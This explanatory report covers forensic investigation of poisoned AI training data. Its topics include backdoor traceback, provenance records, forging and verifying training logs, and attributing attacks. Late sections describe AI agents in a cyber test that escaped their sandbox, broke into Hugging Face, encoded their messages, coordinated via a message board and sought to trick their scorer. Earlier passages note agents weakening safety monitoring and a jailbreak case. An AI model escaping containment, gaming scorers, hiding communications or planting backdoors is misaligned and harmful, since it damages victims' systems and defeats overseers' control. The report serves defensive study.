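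In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machine and sends only the changes in the weights, not the data, to a central server, which combines them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, which estimates how much each participant's updates contributed to a bad output after it appears. The method requires the server to save some of these updates.

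An honest participant can also get a high score. If the model wrongly labels a picture "dog", a participant with thousands of genuine dog pictures will have pushed it towards that label. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, using a random input with the same label.

| Participant | Influence on the bad output | Influence on a random input with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | High | Low |
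| Honest, with many examples of the label | High | High |
| Honest, with few examples of the label | Low | Low |

Jia and colleagues also found that the methods of Shan and colleagues and of Hammoudeh and Lowd do worse when the training data is unbalanced. The firm's data is unbalanced because it contains far more code for some customers than for others.

Both tools identify a dataset or an account, not a person. Jia and colleagues note that a malicious participant could be a genuine one whom an attacker has compromised. UTrace relies on the honesty of whoever reports the bad output, since a dishonest user could submit an output that incriminates an innocent supplier.

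### A few hundred documents can be enough

Souly and colleagues (2025), whose result Banerjee and Aarne cite, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the attacker did not need to poison a fixed share of the data, and larger training sets were not harder to attack. Their backdoor only made the model write gibberish after a trigger. More complicated behaviour may require more documents, and nobody knows whether the number stays constant for much larger models.

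Such small numbers make the poison hard to find. Suppose 250 of 250 million documents are poisoned. Someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag about 250,000 clean documents along with any poisoned ones it caught. Traceback has an advantage because it starts from a known bad output and looks only for data connected to it, but its false-alarm rate still has to be extremely low.

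### Poison that looks clean

Reading the suspicious documents may not reveal which ones caused the behaviour. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. For example, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists developed the same preference. This worked mainly when both models had started from the same weights. Phantom Transfer, an attack described in 2026, applies the idea to more realistic data and works between different models. Even rewriting every example with another model did not stop it.

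Betley and colleagues demonstrated inductive backdoors in late 2025. They trained a model on the Terminator's good intentions in the later films. When they told the model the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the villain's goals instead. Neither that date nor the harmful behaviour appeared in this training data. The model inferred the connection from what it had learned in earlier training.

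In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that an AI model can learn to write broadly similar data. In a stress test, they told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. After enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Having another model rate each example helped to expose the secret loyalties, but it would probably miss data written by someone who had practised getting past such a check.

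Removing data and retraining can still reveal the source of clean-looking poison, because the test measures the data's effect on the model. But with an inductive backdoor, the investigator might trace the behaviour to a whole dataset without finding a single example that a reasonable person would call malicious, and the dataset would then be poor evidence of intent.

A November 2026 finding by Clarke and colleagues complicates even the removal test. In small models, poisoned data that had little effect alone could create a hidden backdoor once they added clean, contrasting data. Removing either set could therefore remove the backdoor, and a careless investigator might blame whoever supplied the clean data. To avoid this, the investigator should also train on each party's data separately and examine what each set contains.

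### Did public text backdoor DeepSeek's model?

Banerjee and Aarne present the DeepSeek R1 case as a successful real-world backdoor, but their source, the blog post *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), shows much less. The text in Pliny's repository was a collection of jailbreaks, prompts for getting past a model's safety rules. The post gives a prompt that mentions Pliny by name and asks the model to free itself in the same way, and reports that R1 complied.

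Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have trained on the repository. They present no training data and no comparison with other prompts or models. They also say the prompt worked without a live internet connection, but do not describe a test that would establish this.

That detail matters because Pliny used live search in a similar trick at about the same time. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said that a jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max worked by getting the model's search tool to fetch text that Pliny had put online months earlier. That text reached the model through its prompt and need not have been in the training data. The security company HiddenLayer also found that R1 was easy to jailbreak in general, so one successful prompt is weak evidence of poisoning. Even if R1 had learned about Pliny in training, it could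 have learned from news articles or social media posts.

Because R1's weights are public, an investigator could get better evidence. They could run the model offline to rule out live search, then replace Pliny's name in the prompt with an invented one. If the prompt worked equally well, the name would not be the trigger. They could also test whether R1 completes distinctive passages from the repository better than models trained before the repository existed.

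The repository's commit history lists what changed in each version and when. If R1 could complete passages added before a certain month but none added later, that would suggest when somebody copied the text. The repository's owner can alter these dates, so a dated copy in an independent web archive would be stronger evidence that the text was public by then. To show that DeepSeek had used the text, an investigator would still need the company's training data or a reliable record of it.

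The published evidence does not establish that R1 was trained on the repository, or that the repository caused the jailbreak to work. It is plausible that R1 was trained on it, since developers collect a great deal of public code.

### Retraining the firm's model

The firm can run the experiment that nobody outside DeepSeek could, because its fine-tuning set is small and its training log contains the settings and the random seed. The firm saved no checkpoints during the original run, so the investigator repeats it, saves ten checkpoints, and uses GAS to score all 40,000 examples against a set of unsafe answers.

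The 240 examples with the suspicious comment all rank in the top 400. A programmer reads the other 160 without knowing which supplier wrote each one. Sixty of them name the customer and contain the same flaw without the comment, and all sixty come from the contractor's set. The remaining 100 are harmless, and most are ordinary database code written by the firm's own engineers.

The investigator now has 300 suspect training examples and fine-tunes new models on different selections of the data. Each row in the table gives the average of three runs with different random seeds. Runs on the same data differed by at most four requests in 100.

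| Training data | Unsafe code per 100 requests naming the customer | Unsafe code per 100 requests naming another customer |
|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 examples | 94 | 3 |
| Without the 240 examples that contain the comment | 41 | 2 |
| Without all 300 suspects | 4 | 3 |
| Without 300 other contractor examples, chosen at random | 94 | 3 |
| Without the contractor's 12,000 examples | 3 | 2 |
| Without 12,000 of the engineers' examples, chosen at random | 95 | 4 |
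| The contractor's 12,000 examples only | 93 | 17 |
| All 40,000 examples, starting from another publisher's model | 89 | 3 |

Retraining without the contractor's data removes the fault, but it also shrinks the training set by 30%, which could itself explain the change. Removing the same number of the engineers' examples makes no difference, so the smaller size does not explain the result. Removing only the 300 suspect examples brings the fault down to its original level, while removing 300 other contractor examples has no effect.

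Without the 240 examples that the text search found, the model still wrote unsafe code for 41 of 100 requests, so the search alone would have left a dangerous model. *Potion* (2024) describes this problem, in which retraining reintroduces a backdoor because the data still contains unidentified poison. *Delta-Influence* (2024) offers another way to look for the remaining poison, which it can trace from a single affected output.

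The last row shows that the fault also appears when the investigator starts from another publisher's model. It therefore doesn't depend on a hidden weakness in the firm's original download, a possibility that the comparison of the weights left open. Ordinary training on the stored data reproduces the fault, so a direct edit to the weights isn't needed to cause it either.

When trained on the contractor's data alone, the model writes unsafe code for other customers more often, in 17 of 100 cases. The engineers' safe examples evidently confined the fault to one customer, much as clean data made the backdoors more precise in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The trigger's precision is therefore little evidence that anyone planned it.

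Somebody could have added the 300 examples to the stored data after the fault was discovered, to frame the contractor. To test this, the investigator measures the probability each model assigns to the exact text of those examples. The deployed model assigns them a far higher probability than the models retrained without them do, and about the same probability as the models trained on all the data do, so its original training data almost certainly included them.

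The investigator can now say that 300 examples in the contractor's set caused the fault. Somebody may have written them to do so, or the contractor's AI assistant may have copied one careless example hundreds of times. The contractor may also have delivered a clean set, and someone at the firm may have added the examples before training. No further test on the model can rule that out, because the model would be the same either way, so the investigator needs a record of the file as it arrived.

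## What must a training pipeline record so that its history can be reconstructed?

Many developers keep no record that could show whether the contractor's file already contained the 300 bad examples when it arrived. In *Same same but also different*, Google's guidance on securing AI supply chains, Chuvakin (2025) writes that training often consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records.

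### The records an investigator needs

Chuvakin advises developers to record where each file came from, who made or changed it, and which data and code went into it. An investigation of tampering needs more detail than this.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | What the firm kept |
|---|---|---|
| Digest, source and arrival time of each dataset | Whether the data has changed since it arrived | The files, but no digests |
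| Every filter or edit applied to the data | Whether someone added or removed examples during preparation | Nothing |
| Versions of the training code and libraries | Whether someone altered the code | Yes |
| Settings and random seeds | How to repeat the run | Yes |
| Order of the training data | Which examples could have affected a given checkpoint | Not directly, but the seed reproduces it |
| Checkpoints with their losses | When the behaviour first appeared | Only the final weights |
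| Account that started each job | Whom to question | A shared account |
| Approvals | Who agreed to the data, the run and the release | One email approving the release |
| Access to storage | Who could have replaced a file, and when | The last 90 days |
| Every merge, compression and conversion up to deployment | Which model the deployed file came from | Yes |

If an AI model wrote some of the data, Banerjee and Aarne want the developer to record which model, because of the risk of subliminal learning.

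The system should also log the files a job opens, not just those its configuration lists. The two often differ in ordinary software. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) cites a study that found faulty lists of this kind in 31 open-source projects.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full record might include the weights before and after every training step, but say this would probably take too much storage. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained in about 81,000 steps. At two bytes per weight, saving the weights after every step would take about 260 terabytes. Gensyn instead released a checkpoint for every 100 steps, which would take 2.6 terabytes, and a digest for every step. At 32 bytes each, the digests would fit in less than three megabytes. An auditor who repeats a step exactly can check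 the result against its digest, but can't restore the model from the digest.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Someone who tampers with a model may also edit the log. In a hash chain, each entry's digest depends on the previous entry's digest, so changing one entry changes all the later digests.

Suppose a log records how many files each job changed. For each entry, a toy hash adds the previous digest to the file count, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. An intruder then changes the second entry from 5 to 0 to hide five altered files.

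| Entry | Original number | Original digest | Number after the edit | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 444 | 12 | 444 |
| 2 | 5 | 613 | 0 | 428 |
| 3 | 8 | 977 | 8 | 132 |

If the intruder changes only the number, it no longer matches the digest, 613. Correcting that digest to 428 makes the third digest wrong. A real log applies a hash such as SHA-256 to the full text of each entry, so an intruder can't find a different text with the same digest.

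An administrator who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every later digest. The resulting chain, 444, 428, 132, is consistent. Signing the entries doesn't help if the administrator also holds the signing key, because they can sign the new version too. The edit is detectable only if someone outside the administrator's control still has the old final digest, 977.

The firm could therefore send its latest digest to an outside witness every hour. An administrator could then rewrite only the last hour's entries. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends committing the digests of training datasets to an append-only log before training starts.

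A Merkle tree makes such a log easier to check. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs until a single digest, the root, covers the whole log. In a log of about a million entries, the firm can prove that one entry was included by showing a witness only that entry and 20 digests. Witnesses should compare roots with each other, because an administrator could show different versions of the log to different people.

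A witness can't tell whether an entry was true when written, or whether an event is missing from the log. The software that writes the log should therefore run separately from the jobs it records. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents inside the company had weakened its safety monitoring, so logs need protection from automated users as well as from people.

### A signed statement for each step

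Unlike a log, which lists events, an attestation links a particular output to its inputs. In-toto is a framework for signed statements about each step in producing software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of specifications for grading how far to trust such statements. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), an SLSA record identifies the finished file, the system that built it, the instructions and settings, and the other files it depended on.

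With such statements, the firm's records might have looked like this, using shortened, invented digests.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the contractor's data | None | c41e | Data store |
| Fine-tune | c41e (contractor's data), 2a96 (engineers' data), 7b20 (original download) | 93fa | Training server |
| Compress | 93fa | e85d | Build server |

The output of each step should be the input of the next. If the compression statement gave its input as 5d17, the investigator would know that someone had altered or replaced the fine-tuned model between the two steps. The statements are much weaker evidence if engineers can write and sign their own, so the higher SLSA levels require a build service that keeps the signing key away from the people whose jobs it runs.

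*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) adapts this to language models. Its statements cover the data, code, software environment, training settings, hardware and run details, and each includes the digest of the resulting model. A "promotion gate" at the entrance to the company's systems would then admit, quarantine or block a model according to this evidence. The paper outlines how to test the gate but reports no results. The statements contain only hashes of the random seeds and hardware details. An investigator can use a hash to confirm a seed that someone supplies, but needs the seed itself to repeat the run, so the developer also has to keep the original seeds and hardware details.

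*Sentry* (2025) describes two other adaptations: Google's Model Transparency project, which applies SLSA and Sigstore to machine learning, and Atlas, a system that produces its statements inside protected hardware. C2PA, a coalition that developed signed histories for photos and videos, has published *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which extends these histories to datasets, software and models.

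### What developers and standards bodies do in 2026

Many developers already use tools that keep part of this history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common combination in which DVC identifies the exact bytes of each dataset and links them to a version of the code, while MLflow records the settings, results and model versions of each run. In an ordinary installation, an administrator can edit MLflow's database or rewrite the code history, so the paper's claim that the two tools together yield "full lineage" is too strong for forensic purposes.

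The summary of an October 2026 talk at OpenSSF's (2026) European conference lists four gaps: pipeline histories that can be altered without detection, fragmented records, training environments that nobody can verify, and unsigned models. NVIDIA and others already sign their models, so the summary is too sweeping when it describes AI models as still outside frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto. However, a signature on a released file doesn't show how the developer trained the model. OpenSSF (2025) planned to add training data sources and hardware to its signed records.

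Standards bodies ask for less than an investigator would want. According to AI News, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (December 2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, requires developers to provide hashes of model components and to document the web address and collection time of public training data. A web page can change, so developers should also keep a hash of what they collected. SLSA recommends a format for its records but does not require it, so investigators may have to piece together records in different formats.

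### Why honest reruns give different weights

Even a complete set of signed records can be false if the person who controlled the training server lied. An auditor can test the records by repeating the training, but the result will rarely match exactly.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it instead adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

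Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different processor models group them differently, which can change the result. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that produces 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another. The "deterministic mode" in common training software makes results repeatable only on the same kind of machine. Because each training step starts from the result of the last, tiny differences can grow, so an auditor can't treat a mismatch between the original run and a rerun as evidence of tampering on its own.

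### Proof-of-learning and how to forge it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) allows for some difference between the original training run and a rerun. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which examples were used between them. A verifier checks that the starting weights look random, then reruns some of the segments between consecutive checkpoints. For each segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded examples and measures how far the result is from the second checkpoint. If honest reruns end up 0.02 apart and separately trained models 1.0 apart, the verifier might accept any distance below 0.05.

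Jia, Yaghini and colleagues meant this mainly for ownership disputes and outsourced training. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. Their verifier saves time by repeating only the segments in which the weights changed most, because a forged record would probably contain large jumps in the weights.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published the first attack in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. The forger invents checkpoints less than the tolerance apart, then alters the training examples slightly so that training on them barely changes the weights. A verifier who repeats a segment gets a result close to the segment's first checkpoint, and therefore close enough to the next invented checkpoint to pass.

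Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only when the tolerance was generous, so a verifier could block it by choosing a stricter one. But they also developed attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. These attacks exploited the tolerance and the rule of checking only the largest changes, which lets a forger influence which segments the verifier repeats. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can design a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how training works.

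Forged training logs are more relevant to a tampering inquiry when they hide poisoned data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how someone can replace the examples in a log with others that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. A dishonest developer could in principle use this method to remove poisoned examples from the record and still pass a check that reruns the logged training.

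### Fixing the order of the data in advance

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make this harder by calculating the random seed from the dataset itself:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

The random seed is a hash of the training examples' digests, joined end to end, and a number that the developer can change between experiments. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If a forger changes one letter of one example, the seed changes and the recorded checkpoints no longer fit the new order.

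Choi and colleagues check this fit using a memorisation score, the average loss on text the model has not seen minus the loss on a training example. Losses of 3.2 and 3.0, for example, give a score of 0.2. The score tends to peak just after the model trains on the example, so examples from the seventh segment should score highest at the seventh checkpoint.

The new tests were tried on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on public models with up to a billion. When checkpoints from two different runs were joined, the model's memory of earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join. Checkpoints made by blending two real ones lacked the usual peaks. The tests need only 1% of the data and about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

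However, a verifier can't test whether a model has memorised data that the developer never disclosed. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added program code equal to 5% of the data in one training segment. The memorisation test didn't detect it, but the weights changed by an unusual amount, and rerunning the training for that segment confirmed the difference.

A backdoor may need far less data. Each segment in that experiment contained about 490 million tokens. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in other models averaged 1,150 tokens each. That makes about 290,000 tokens in total, which is 0.06% of a segment and about 85 times less than Choi and colleagues detected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect backdoors planted with a little extra data or a small edit to the weights. It also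 doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of the training data as it goes, so nobody can hash that data beforehand.

The method requires developers to show the verifier their data and weights. To avoid this, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the checks on a sealed cluster that both sides trust. The verifier would receive only digests and the result.

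### How many segments should an auditor repeat?

Repeating every segment would take as much compute as the original training, so auditors usually repeat a random sample. If f of the N segments are false and the auditor repeats r segments, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − C(N − f, r) ÷ C(N, r), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching one by repeating 50 | Chance of catching one by repeating 300 |
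|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 50 | 93% | More than 99.9% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false segment and that the developer can't predict which segments the auditor will check. The auditor should therefore choose the segments only after receiving the digests of all the checkpoints.

Rerunning randomly chosen training segments works well for catching a developer who has fabricated much of a model's history, but it is a poor way to find a single act of tampering, because all the poisoned data can fit into one segment. If training is divided into 1,000 segments, an auditor would have to rerun 950 of them to have a 95% chance of catching that one.

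An investigator who already knows the harmful behaviour can search more efficiently by testing the saved checkpoints for it. If the behaviour persists once it appears, testing the middle checkpoint shows which half of training it appeared in. Halving the range with each test narrows 1,000 segments to one in about ten tests. The investigator can then rerun that segment and examine its data and access logs.

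### Making reruns match exactly

An auditor who can rerun training exactly no longer needs to allow for the small differences that forgers exploit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has both the developer and the auditor calculate with extra precision and round regularly. This removes most differences between their results, but some can remain when a value falls near the boundary between rounding up and down. For example, if the developer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records its rounding choice in such cases, and the auditor copies it.

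The auditor repeats the whole run, builds a Merkle tree from its checkpoints, and compares the root with that of the original run's tree. If the roots differ, a binary search finds the first step at which the runs diverged, and a judge needs to repeat only that step. Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches across three types of NVIDIA chip, but their largest model had only 117 million weights.

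Gensyn's Open-1B is more than ten times larger. Its training software does every calculation in a fixed order, so someone with an ordinary computer can repeat a step that originally ran on 48 data-centre chips and should get identical bits. This made training about five times slower than with optimised standard software. Gensyn could afford to train on only a tenth of the data used for a comparable model, and Open-1B performs worse on standard tests.

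Donaghy and colleagues write that the run results in a single hash that proves the model was trained exactly as declared, but the hash proves this only after auditors have repeated all of the roughly 81,000 steps. If volunteers chose steps at random, they would need to repeat around 960,000 to cover every step, so it would be better to assign the steps. Gensyn's calculation library is also proprietary, and an auditor who uses it would reproduce any fault hidden in it.

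### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded into the environment, so an outsider can check which program is running. If that program also hashes the training data and the resulting weights, the signed result links the data to the weights without anyone having to rerun the training.

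In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that such protection did not yet work across several graphics processors. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that also encrypts the connections between them. That system could be enough for fine-tuning a model like the firm's, but it does not show that the protection works across the thousands of chips in a frontier training run. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor.

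Developers can also train on ordinary hardware and use a protected processor to check samples of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this to fine-tuning, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies it to training that protects personal data. The odds of detection are calculated as before, so the check can still miss a single false segment.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving as many steps as Open-1B took would require more than two years, even though the image model is 160 times smaller than Open-1B. The paper describes proofs of full training as "prohibitively expensive" for language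 models.

Their own system lets a developer prove what a finished model scored on a test, but it reveals nothing about the model's training history. The developer commits to the model, and an auditor chooses the test questions. A regulator could use such a proof to check that a company has not quietly substituted a worse model for the test. The system works on models with more than a billion weights, with proving times of 41 to 59 seconds, although these times are totals from separate tests of the main calculations, not measurements of one complete proof.

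### When every record is true

Even if the firm had used all these methods, the model would still have written unsafe code, because the firm really did train it on 300 bad examples. The contractor's file would have had a correct digest, the training server would have signed a true statement, and every rerun would have matched. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes verifying training as "hollow without credible claims about the data".

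Good records can show when data or a model entered the pipeline, through which account, and whether anyone changed it afterwards. By themselves, they can't expose poisoned web pages that a developer collected in good faith, a downloaded model that already had a backdoor, or a malicious dataset that an authorised employee approved.

### What the firm's records show

The investigator repeats the fine-tuning five times with the recorded settings and seed, on the same type of chip. Each of the five resulting models differs from the original by 4% to 5% of the distance that fine-tuning moved the weights, and they differ from each other by about the same amount. The original therefore looks like another untampered run, although that variation could mask a small edit to the weights.

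The firm's storage log goes back only 90 days, and the contractor delivered its data before then. But the contractor sent the file through a commercial transfer service, which calculated a SHA-256 digest during the upload and stored it on its own servers, where administrators at the firm and the contractor have no access to it. The digest matches the file in the firm's storage, so the 300 examples were already in the file at delivery.

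The transfer service also recorded the upload time and the account, which belonged to the contractor, but not who was using the account.

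## Who did it?

The transfer service's record shows which of the contractor's accounts uploaded the file, but not who was using it. It may have been an employee of the contractor, an intruder with a stolen password, or an AI agent, since some companies now let agents prepare and send files. Investigators of ordinary break-ins have faced this problem for decades and have developed ways to narrow down the suspects and express how sure they are.

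### A machine, an account, a person or a sponsor

Suppose a company in Brazil pays a freelancer in Spain to steal a Canadian's password and send a poisoned dataset through a rented server in Finland. The attack can correctly be attributed to the server, the Canadian's account, the freelancer or the company. Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, distinguishes several such types of attribution and notes that the victim can never be completely certain of any of them. Naming the party ultimately responsible also raises legal and political questions that technical evidence cannot settle.

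Evidence from a model helps less the further an investigator moves from the machine to the sponsor.

| To identify | The model or its data may show | Investigators also need |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Which type of chip did the training, if an exact rerun matches on only one type | Server and network logs |
| The account | Which supplier's data caused the behaviour | Login and upload records |
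| The person | What the author must have known, such as a customer's name | Drafts, devices and interviews |
| The sponsor | Who would gain from the hidden behaviour | Payments, messages and intelligence from informants or intercepts |

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators establish how the attack worked. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was, including how much preparation and inside knowledge it took. At the strategic level, they decide who was responsible and why. In the firm's case, the tactical answer is that 300 bad examples arrived in the contractor's file. Little is known yet at the operational level, but whoever wrote the examples knew the customer's name and probably expected the firm to train on the file.

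The Diamond Model, which three US analysts published in 2013, helps investigators use what they know about an intrusion to find out what they don't. It describes every intrusion by four linked features: the adversary, the capability they used, the infrastructure they used to deliver it, and the victim. In the firm's case, the capability is the set of poisoned examples, the infrastructure is the contractor's account and the transfer service, and the victims are the firm and its customer. To identify the adversary, the investigator can start from any of these three known features, for instance by checking what else the same account has uploaded, and to whom.

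In 2018 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a guide to cyber attribution. It lists five kinds of indicator: the attacker's habits (tradecraft), infrastructure, malware, apparent intent, and information from outside sources. It also defines three levels of confidence. High confidence means the evidence leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and only circumstantial evidence supports any alternative. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence favours one answer, but the evidence has large gaps.

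Security companies use similar scales. Under Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence generally requires consistent, high-quality reports from several sources and few gaps or assumptions. But there is no common standard. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, found that when governments publicly blamed someone for a cyber operation, they only sometimes gave evidence and rarely stated a level of confidence. Indictments are often more specific. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* counts more than a dozen US indictments since 2014, ten of them in 2018, that together implicated four foreign states.

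### The clue that somebody forged

Attackers know what investigators look for, and some leave false evidence. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disabled the organisers' computer systems. One component contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, and this record exactly matched malware from a North Korean group. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky compared the record with the rest of the program and found that the program was built with much newer tools than the record listed, so somebody had copied the record in. In 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

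A clue is much weaker evidence if other attackers could forge it, even if it would rarely appear by chance. Suppose 90% of attacks by the North Korean group would contain this record, and an unrelated program would match it by chance once in 10,000 times. If coincidence were the only other explanation, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000. If 5% of other attackers would copy the record to frame the group, the ratio is only about 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, because forgery is then far more likely than coincidence.

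Most clues in training data are easy to forge. Anyone can write code comments in a foreign language or have an AI model imitate somebody's programming style. Someone who wanted to frame the firm's contractor would have put the bad examples where the investigator found them. The Cipher Brief argues that a false flag can succeed without fooling intelligence services, which have other sources, if it makes the public doubt the attribution.

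### An intruder at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Three days after cutting off the attacker's access, its staff could describe the break-in quite well but couldn't say who was behind it.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attacker got in by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The attacker then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The many rapid actions, spread over a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, indicated an AI system. The company thought the system resembled software for security research, but did not know which model it used, or even whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or an open one. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes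 that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Much of the evidence came from the attacker's own logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's summary of its later technical timeline. The attacker had first taken over someone else's sandbox and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the attacker's logs from it and matched them with their own. They grouped the actions they could recover, about 17,600 from 9 to 13 July, into about 6,280 clusters.

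The attacker had also encoded many of its messages. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the attacker's key. There were too many records to read by hand in the time available, so Hugging Face analyzed them with AI models. Commercial models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

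### How the source came to light

OpenAI writes in its technical report that it first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, asking on 17 July whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to exploit known software flaws. The agents had escaped their isolated environment and had been storing files in someone's account on an outside service.

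On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and said its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) concludes from an OpenAI conference talk that the company realised during this exchange that it was the source. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models the next day.

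High confidence is justified that the attack came from OpenAI's agents, although none of these matches would have been enough alone. The server name could have appeared because an outsider routed the attack through OpenAI or planted the name as a false flag. Users had exposed some of the credentials the agents used on the public internet, so two unrelated thieves could have found them. But two companies had separately found the same credentials and the same outside account, and OpenAI also had records of its agents using them. OpenAI had no motive to invent an attack by its own models.

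The matches depended on OpenAI looking at its own systems and then contacting the victim, neither of which a criminal group would have done. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the test. On 27 June its responders traced an internal network scan to an ExploitGym run and noticed that agents were leaving each other messages, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

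### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on their six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of an improvised message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

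Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, which had looked to Hugging Face like the work of a single agent. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose usual cyber safeguards were off for the test. The researchers could trace individual steps to individual agents, including the first to find working credentials and the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. To check that their transcripts were fairly complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

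Access to the agents' reasoning also changed the account of their motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and had already worked out the answer code they were supposed to capture. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The actions fit both explanations, so the reasoning, which a victim would not normally have, is the better evidence here.

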